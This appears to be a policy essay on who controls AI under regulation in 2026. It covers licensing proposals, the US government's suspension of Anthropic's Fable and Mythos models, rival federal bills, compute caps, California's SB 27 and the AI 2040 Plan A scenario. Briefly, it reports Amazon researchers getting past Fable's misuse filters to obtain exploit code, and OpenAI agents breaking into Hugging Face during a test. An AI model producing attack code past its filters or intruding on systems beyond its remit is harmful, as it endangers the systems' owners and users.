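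Neel Guha and co-authors argued instead, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, that proposals to regulate AI often don't match the harms that prompted them. Those harms include biased hiring tools, fraud, monopoly and possible catastrophes. A licence for the largest models would do little about biased hiring tools and could make monopoly worse. Guha and co-authors also doubted that government had the technical means or the staff to run a licensing scheme.

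Anderljung and colleagues had partly answered this criticism in advance by limiting their proposal to severe threats to public safety and leaving other harms to other laws. They mostly agreed with the critics about feasibility, writing that nobody yet had a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities, and without one an official can rely on little except the applicant's own account and a general impression of the company.

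### Andreessen's account of the 2024 meetings

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in interviews in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him in meetings that spring not to fund AI start-ups. By his account, they said the government intended to let two or three large companies build AI under its control and would shield them from competition. Andreessen says he objected that universities everywhere taught the mathematics behind AI, and that the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, as it did with nuclear weapons research, and could do the same again. He has said the meetings helped persuade him to support Donald Trump.

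This is one side's account of private conversations, and Andreessen's firm invests in the start-ups that such a policy would have shut out. The administration's published policy was much milder. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but not to get permission for them. In July 2024, a couple of months after the meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. An official may well have privately speculated about something harsher. The account is good evidence that an influential investor came to fear such a policy, but much weaker evidence that the government planned one.

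### Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos

The first important restriction on a model's release in 2026 came from its maker, Anthropic. In April the company decided that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too good at breaking into computer systems for general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies so that they could prepare defences before others had similar tools. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* names Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among them, and doubts whether they all deserved to be trusted with it.

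A few large firms could use a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy, which was close to what Howard had predicted, although no official chose these firms and no law made Anthropic hold the model back. The justification was reasonable, since a flaw in Microsoft's or Apple's software exposes a vast number of people, and those companies are the ones that can repair it.

The government wanted access too, although it was in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration declared Anthropic a risk to the defence supply chain and banned it from federal contracts. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, a federal judge blocked the ban in March and called it "First Amendment retaliation", but an appeals court sided with the military in April. By May, as Platformer's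 *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes, some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others were trying to get Mythos to more agencies.

### The government takes Fable offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong filters against misuse and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer filters, available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

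Three days later BIS ordered Anthropic to suspend both versions for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. eWeek reports that the White House gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
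| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | US organisations that the government approved |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | The approved US organisations, with others waiting |

The order came after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order removed almost no danger, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models.

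The officials had some reason to be nervous. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable is Mythos behind filters, and somebody had just got past one of those filters. On 12 June officials could not know how much further the method would go, and a pause of a few weeks to find out is not absurd.

The procedure is harder to defend. A free-speech analysis from the Cato Institute objected that the government had forced major models offline with no public explanation. More than 100 security researchers protested that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Officials also used export law, which Congress wrote to keep goods and technology from reaching foreigners, to stop a product they thought would be dangerous if anyone misused it. The 2018 Act behind most of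 BIS's controls exempts the agency's decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so Anthropic would have had few ways to challenge the order even if it had wanted to.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the government's motive difficult to judge. The government had already tried to blacklist the company, and now it had a way to shut off the company's best product. But the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. Both facts are more consistent with concern about hacking than with retaliation.

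### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also rejects harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CyberScoop expected Fable to become even harder to use for defending computer systems, the work that the security researchers had wanted to protect.

Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, to share information quickly when somebody defeats a filter, and to set aside staff and a significant amount of computing power for government testing. It proposed a common scale for the severity of these filter failures, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A published scale would give officials less room for arbitrary decisions. However, some of the industry's largest companies would have written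 the standard that their smaller competitors will have to meet, although Anthropic has invited others to join.

Together these promises look much like the deployment licence of 2023, except that no statute sets the criteria. In July, Astral Codex Ten described the informal rule as one under which companies "voluntarily" hold back a release until they can prove to the government that they have good safeguards against hacking. At that time Anthropic was still choosing to keep Mythos closed to the general public, while working with the government to add more partners. In November it announced successors to both models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

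If licences had written requirements, a company would at least know what it had to prove. Under the informal system, a start-up with a powerful new model has to guess what will satisfy federal officials. It also has fewer government contacts than Anthropic, which had worked with officials on model testing for nearly two years before the ban.

### Two bills about who can stop a model

Two federal proposals would replace this arrangement with a law. The main one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The other is a draft that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Politico published it on 16 October, and Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) covered the story the same day.

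Neither bill would require a company to get a licence to build or sell a model. The bills differ mainly in who checks the companies and who can stop a release.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate developers | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
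| When a judge can first review the case | After a final order, which may come 45 days into the suspension | Before the block takes effect |
| How the judge treats Commerce's view | Upholds the order unless it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question "without deference" |
| How safety standards can change later | Commerce reviews its rules every year | Congress must pass another law |

Both bills set a similar threshold for a catastrophe: more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. California's AI laws use the same figures. Before anyone can block a model, the danger must also be imminent and have one of a few listed causes, such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control.

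The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model's sale, its development or even its use inside the company on a "preliminary determination" of imminent danger, without warning if the danger seemed too urgent to give one. This provisional order could last 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary would decide the result, and courts could review the order before it became final only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

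If such a law had existed in June, an order against Fable on 12 June could have run until 27 July without a judge reviewing the evidence. The actual ban ended on 30 June, so all of it could have passed without that review. The Secretary would at least have had to send Congress the order and its preliminary basis within three days, and publish the reasons for any final order.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. This looks like a response to the June ban, but BIS justified that ban by citing national security and the risk of diversion. An official who gave those reasons again, without mentioning catastrophe, could argue that the clause did not apply.

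Anthropic's draft is stricter, barring any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model and requiring Commerce to prove its case to a judge. Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could leave the government with less power to stop a dangerous model than it has now. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

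Anthropic had taken a different position in June, when it published a policy framework asking for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted at the time to keep state AI rules unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft turned those earlier ideas into legislative language and did not include everything the company would like. Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would rewrite it. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, arguing that a company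 that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept.

The FRONTIER Act clearly gives officials more discretion than Anthropic's draft, so anyone whose main worry is a government that rations AI at will should prefer the draft on this point. But the draft is too slow for open-weight models. Anthropic can switch off a model on its own servers at any time, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a court case that begins after the release would come too late to stop its spread.

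Congress could let the government act almost as quickly while still requiring a judge's approval. In urgent cases, federal courts already issue temporary restraining orders within a day or so, sometimes before the other side has appeared, and such an order normally expires within 14 days. A law could let the Secretary suspend a model immediately but require a judge's approval within the week, which neither bill does.

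### Which bill protects the incumbents

The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the biggest companies. Only a "very large" developer must hire a licensed evaluator, which must report on the company at least every six months. To count as very large, a developer must have taken in more than $5 billion over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers in a lower tier, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, must register, publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents this as a way to spare smaller innovators.

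That is the reverse of the pattern Peltzman described. The bill may be too lenient toward newcomers. A company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a laboratory with $20 billion from investors and no product to sell would fall outside both tiers. It could train an extremely capable model and use it internally without hiring an evaluator.

Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. This is a safeguard against the spreading enforcement that critics predict. However, dangerous abilities may become available below 10²⁶ operations, and Commerce would then have no power to extend the rules to cover them.

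Under the FRONTIER Act, the scarce licences would be those for evaluators. Every very large developer would need a licensed evaluator, and the Commerce Department would decide how many exist. If it approved only two or three, they could charge high fees, and their former officials and engineers would be in great demand. The bill's drafters evidently saw the problem, because they required a yearly report to Congress on competition in this market and on evaluators' independence from the AI industry. The bill would also give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct.

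Anthropic's draft avoids that scarcity by letting anyone register as an evaluator. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research institute LawAI, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Open entry normally benefits buyers, and here the buyers are the companies being audited, which would most like a lenient report. Ben Lorica makes a similar point about private testing firms in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. Developers would also choose their own evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but an evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved unsafe.

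Anthropic's draft protects incumbents more than the other bill does, but mainly from the government and demanding inspectors, and it does little to protect them from new competitors. Both bills also replace many state rules with a national one, which helps any company that sells across the country.

It is unclear whether Commerce could use its new powers well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little thought the bill's drafters gave to the staff who would run the system. The bill establishes the responsible official, an Under Secretary for AI Security, in a single line among the definitions. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies tend to capture regulators that lack expertise.

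LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. For now, BIS could order another model offline as it did in June, and the developer would have no more protection than Anthropic had.

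## Caps on research computing and data centres inside the United States

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft deal with models that somebody already considers dangerous. Newer proposals would slow the development of such models by limiting how much of its own computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. Local and environmental campaigners instead want to stop the construction of data centres. People call both ideas compute caps, but a limit on research would leave more computing power for ordinary customers, while a limit on construction would leave less.

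### A cap on research instead of chips

The most detailed plan for a research cap comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2040. Their cap would apply to a share of each company's compute, and companies could still buy as many chips as they liked.

Under the plan, a company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records how long the job took, what type of chip it ran on, who started it, and which model or data it used. If an AI agent launched the job, the log identifies the agent. For customer use, the log also keeps the conversation, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider does not store what users send or receive.

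The company then expresses the computing power of its different chips in a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not. AI classifiers do part of the sorting and people do the rest. The company publishes each group's share of computing, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as non-capability work. An outside auditor then checks the figures.

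The plan's weak point is deciding which computing jobs count toward the cap. Dean and Larsen count any job that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and they admit they have no crisp definition. Training a model to say when it is unsure, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, so on a literal reading the job uses up part of the cap. A lenient auditor would let companies relabel much of their research as safety work, and a strict one would restrict real safety research. Auditors therefore have most of the discretion in this plan, at least until a government adopts it.

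Dean and Larsen's example company spends 64% of its compute on capability research. Another 2% serves customers but produces data that the company trains on, so the capability total is 66%. The version on their group's blog (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also shows the company after a cut to 20%. The last column below applies a 15% cap and divides the freed compute in the same proportions.

| Use of the company's compute | No cap | Capped at 20% | Capped at 15% |
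|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 54% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% | 12% |
| Safety and other non-capability research | 4% | 11% | 12% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |

If every large developer made this change, the compute available to customers would rise from 21 units to about 54, counting the 2% on both kinds of duty. On the demand curve used earlier, P = 100 − Q, the price would fall from 79 to 46. Real prices would probably fall by less, because developers buy many of their chips for research and would order fewer under a cap. But it is clear enough that prices would fall, whereas a ceiling on total chips would raise them.

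Under a cap on research computing, subscribers would at first get more use of today's models at a lower price, but they would wait longer for better ones. Later price declines would also slow, because capability research includes the search for better algorithms, which is a large part of why the same quality of AI gets cheaper each year.

Like the 7% rule in the Diffusion Framework, a percentage cap favours companies that already have a lot of chips. For every chip it uses for research, a company must own almost seven in total and find another use for the rest. That is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users and very hard for a laboratory with no product.

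### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each improvement helps produce the next.

Any such estimate depends on how much research slows when it loses compute. Cutting research from 66% to 15% of a company's compute leaves it with 23% of its former research compute. If research speed were proportional to compute, a year's work would take 4.4 years. If speed rose with the square root of compute, because researchers dropped their least promising experiments first, the same work would take 2.1 years. Under the square-root assumption, the cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year if the explosion would otherwise have happened about eleven months after the cap began.

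The cap also allows more research compute as companies add chips. A company that doubled its chips every year would regain its old amount of research compute in a little over two years, while still reporting that research used 15% of its total. Even an honest auditor might miss some research, though Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. If they mean six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

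Larsen and Dean call the extra year "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. Critics predict that a mild limit will lead to a stricter one, and in this case Larsen and Dean intend it to.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, three weeks after Dean and Larsen published their plan, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which includes a similar cap. The bill is still a proposal. The legislature's session begins in earnest on 4 January, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

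*Analyzing SB 27* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, gives the fullest account of the bill's terms. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. The bill covers a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the computation used to train GPT-4, and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past twelve months. Becker said this would cover five laboratories but did not name them, according to *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026).

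| Part of SB 27 | What it would do | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Research cap | Limit the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier AI research | 1 April 2027 |
| Waiting period | Keep a new model out of AI research for a set time after its last training | 1 April 2027 |
| State powers | Let the Office of Emergency Services slow AI progress in other ways, or require a minimum share for safety | July 2027 |
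| Independent checks | Have outsiders verify the companies' monthly reports | 1 October 2028 |

Becker has not yet filled in the bill's two most important numbers, the percentage for the cap and the length of the waiting period.

During the waiting period, a company could sell the new model, test it, train it further and use it for safety and security work, but not use it to automate its own frontier research. This partly answers Jeremy Howard's fear that insiders would keep the best AI for themselves, because customers could use a new model for research before its maker could. Lifland and colleagues list this earlier access as a problem, since a start-up could do the research with a frontier developer's model and pass the results back to the developer.

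California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, Focal News reports. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The cap is one percentage for every covered company, so officials could not favour particular companies by name, as BIS does with chip exports. But they would still set the percentage, and for a company with a $10 billion annual compute bill, each percentage point is worth $100 million of research. That would give the company a reason to lobby them at every quarterly review.

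Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, rejects the charge that the bill would amount to regulatory capture, since it restricts only the leading laboratories, not their smaller competitors. That is a good answer to the usual complaint about start-ups, but the five leading laboratories might not lose from the bill. Each spends so much on research partly to keep up with the others, and a limit that binds all five would let each one spend less without falling behind.

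The bill's supporters include employees of the covered companies. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will back it. They say they fear a catastrophe, and nothing in the public record suggests they are seeking market share. But the bill fits the critics' description of how such limits begin. In August, the AI Futures Project published its ideas for slowing American AI. It then advised a sponsor, and a version was before the legislature by December.

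### How far the bill would have to reach

Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that the bill will not do enough. Both the cap and the waiting period apply only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold may soon outperform an older one above it. Companies could then do their research with small models, to which neither rule applies. Lifland and colleagues want to remove or revise this exemption.

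They have a point, but it is also what critics mean when they say that enforcement spreads. California's current AI law, SB 53, applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP and relies on openness. Its findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cover incident reports, whistleblowers and public trust. Fifteen months later, legislators propose to lower the threshold tenfold and to set quantities, and the bill's supporters already want it lower. However, the evidence of danger has grown over the same period. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and California's attorney general, who is sponsoring SB 27, has sued OpenAI over it.

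Measurement is another difficulty, because the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company rates its chips by their advertised speed. Half of its advertised capacity is in chips that reach 60% of that speed in practice, and the other half is in chips that reach 30%. If it does all its research on the better chips, it can report 15% while actually using 20%. For the first eighteen months, nobody outside the company would have to check, and Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would have no power to audit.

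Violations could cost $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but that percentage is blank too. Only the attorney general could bring a case.

The April start date looks optimistic. A California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year, and an earlier start requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform human AI researchers during 2027, and one of them gives a median estimate of May, so even April may be too late for their purposes. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

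Other California senators want to go further. Their package, introduced the same day, includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### What the companies have offered

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded a week later with *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposed four ways to start within the United States.

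The simplest proposal was a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. The next was to set minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work. A company might have to use 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. It would also have to publish the code and results of its safety work so that it couldn't hide capability research there. Another proposal was to let companies automate research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.

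Lifland and colleagues favoured, in principle, a ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would judge company by company. Their example was a risk of existential catastrophe below 1% per month. A company that stayed at that ceiling all year would run a risk of about 11%, so the choice of ceiling matters a great deal. They concede that this option is less robust than the others to "government malice and/or incompetence", because risk assessment is subjective. A fixed share of compute is a cruder measure of danger, but officials would find it much harder to manipulate.

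On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capability research, a short voluntary version of SB 27's waiting period. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other developers' work continue in the meantime. If the estimate is even roughly right, it is a strong argument that only a limit on all developers would achieve much.

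OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a common limit the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts the next word in a text. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/4 and the next word 1/16, its perplexity over the two is the square root of 4 × 16, or 8, the same as if it had given each word a probability of 1/8. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

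Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. That can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it any better at predicting text. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, welcomes perplexity as one of several measures, and it probably shouldn't be given more weight than that.

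The same essay discusses a proposal from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to require companies to release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research. Of all these limits, this one would do the most to narrow the gap between insiders and everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks it would create perverse incentives. A company in a hurry to do research, for example, would have a reason to release a model before finishing its safety tests.

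### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a federal lawsuit that four subscribers to AI services filed on 18 September 2026, comparing the companies to a cartel for agreeing to hold back their products. Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed within the day. The subscribers say this was an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

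Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that American competition lawyers have voiced the same fear. The precedents give them good reason. In 1978 an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Court held that antitrust law does not let competitors defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Restricting research instead of prices would not help the AI companies either. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

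The companies' best defence is that they have not agreed to anything yet. Four executives have said publicly that a slowdown would be good, but that falls short of a contract, and courts normally want evidence of an agreement beyond similar behaviour. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would restrict them all, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961. The July letter was largely such a petition. Both defences would become much weaker if the companies agreed among themselves on a shared perplexity limit.

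The comparison to a cartel is only half right economically. A typical cartel sells less and charges more. Under a research cap, companies would sell more computing and probably charge less for it, but they would hold back improvement. They could still profit. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company with a $10 billion compute bill would move $5.1 billion of it from capability research, mostly to work that customers pay for, and would not have to worry that its main competitors were using the time to get ahead. A cartel also has to keep newcomers out, and neither SB 27 nor a voluntary pact would stop a new company or a Chinese one from catching up. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and fewer American discoveries to steal.

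Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem. He wrote in September that it would help if the government would mediate "or at least enable" talks between the laboratories. The government could do this under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises. A state law such as SB 27 would avoid the problem more simply, since a company can obey a legal cap without agreeing on anything with its competitors.

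Antitrust law thus gives companies that want a slowdown a reason to seek it through the government. People who dislike state control of AI may prefer a voluntary pact, but that is the option most likely to be illegal. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, also says AI could kill everyone if powerful companies decide how safe it should be through "private self-serving agreements".

### Stopping construction

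The campaign against data centres has different supporters and reasons. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups, including Greenpeace and Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for one the same month. Their complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution. In April 2026 Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* described a proposal in Maine to pause projects above 20 megawatts while officials studied the effects on the grid and communities.

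Maine's proposal was about the grid, and a 20-megawatt threshold makes sense for that, but it would do almost nothing to limit dangerous AI. At about 1.5 kilowatts per installed chip, a 20-megawatt site could run some 13,000 H100s, enough to train GPT-4 in two months. A company that wanted a bigger site could build it in another state.

"Elite" is an odd word for these campaigners. A homeowner in Maine worried about the electric bill gains no power over who gets to use AI and will collect no scarcity rent. In this case, the critics cannot rely on the claim that insiders design limits for their own benefit.

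The charge of state-run scarcity doesn't depend on showing that data centre owners asked for a limit, because a limit may enrich people who never asked for it. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in 1983 about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers made money from. Owners of existing data centres are in the bootleggers' position. A national moratorium would in effect give a free permit to everyone who had built in time. In the earlier worked example, if it froze supply at 50 units, their owners would receive the whole 1,500 above cost, or 30 a unit, every year.

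Most of these free permits would go to the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent compute, would pay more when their contracts came up for renewal, and a start-up would have to outbid them both.

Big owners may still have reason to oppose a moratorium. Suppose a company owns 5 units today and expects to own 25 in a few years, when it thinks the price will be 40. With growth, it would earn 25 × 20 = 500 above cost. Under the moratorium, it would earn only 5 × 30 = 150, so it has good reason to oppose it. An owner with no plans to expand would do better under the moratorium, as would any company whose competitors had planned to build more than it had planned to.

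A moratorium also doesn't limit how companies use the chips they already have. The owner of a full data centre can use 66% of its capacity for capability research, and may raise that share if it expects better models to earn more than customers pay today. The moratorium would then mainly affect hospitals, universities and small software companies that rent computing power by the hour, while frontier research continued.

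A state whose real concern is the grid could collect the scarcity rent itself. It could auction a fixed number of megawatts of new connections, or charge every large site a yearly fee, and use the money to cut household bills. Existing owners would like the fee much less than a moratorium because they would have to pay it too.

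## AI 2040's Plan A: a United States–China deal on chips

SB 27 would bind only companies within California's jurisdiction. Five months earlier, in July 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who now support the bill, had published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China limit AI together. In the scenario, the two governments reach an agreement called Plan A in 2029. It delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically all mental tasks, from 2030 to 2040.

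Plan A would let the US and Chinese governments monitor nearly every AI chip in the world. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research was permissible, cap the world's computing power and create "state-administered scarcity rents". The AI Futures Project rejects this in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, arguing that its plan would spread power more widely than the status quo does.

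### How the deal would work

The two governments would first locate the chips. Only a few companies design or make advanced chips, all in the United States, China or countries close to one of the two, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory. To find chips already sold, they would look for large data centres and check the makers' sales records. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and drafted some of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the team expects these methods to find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could visit.

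According to Astral Codex Ten, the deal would require chip factories and chip buyers to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell. Data centres would have to show that they were secure against hackers, publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they were running. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either government halt them at any time. Until that was ready, they would have cruder off switches.

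If one country halted the other's chips, the other could do the same. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. To keep the threat believable, the scenario puts some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, where the other country could easily reach them.

With the chips accounted for, the governments would set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it in both countries at the same time. Private companies would keep training and selling models below the ceiling. The ceiling would rise quickly in the early 2030s and stop in the middle of the decade, at about the level of the best human experts. AIs at that level would then spend years working out how to make more capable ones safe. Companies would have to publish their research so that anyone with enough chips could repeat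 it. Regulators could ban lines of research they thought too dangerous. After 2030, neither country would let its companies train new open-weight models.

Plan A limits models, chips and research, but its limit on the number of chips is much looser than the other two. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, total compute in the scenario still grows about 100-fold by 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040.

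### What the authors recommend and what they predict

In the post that launched *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. They recommend that governments adopt the deal, but they also predict what would happen afterwards, including how much the economy would grow and how many companies would be at the frontier.

*AI 2040* doesn't expect governments to follow its advice. Individual authors put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15%, and they estimate a 48% chance that such an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, as Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Together, these estimates imply a 2 to 8% chance that Plan A happens and lasts a decade without serious impairment. According to Timewell, the authors think a continued race is most likely, at 25 to 50%.

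Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised and helped improve the drafts, thinks the format blurs this distinction. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises his critique, *Selective Optimism*, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Ngo calls Plan A an optimistic forecast, and says it is hard to tell which events the authors included because they want them to happen and which they included for realism.

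Whether the scenario is a forecast or a hope matters a good deal for the argument about power, because the governments that run the deal pause at the right moment, ban the right research and share the proceeds. A forecast that they would do this needs some evidence about how such bodies behave, while if it is a hope, every prediction that depends on it is no more reliable than the hope itself. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the realistic parts from the aspirational ones, and the AI Futures Project has admitted it would have liked to do better on this.

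### Phones and laptops

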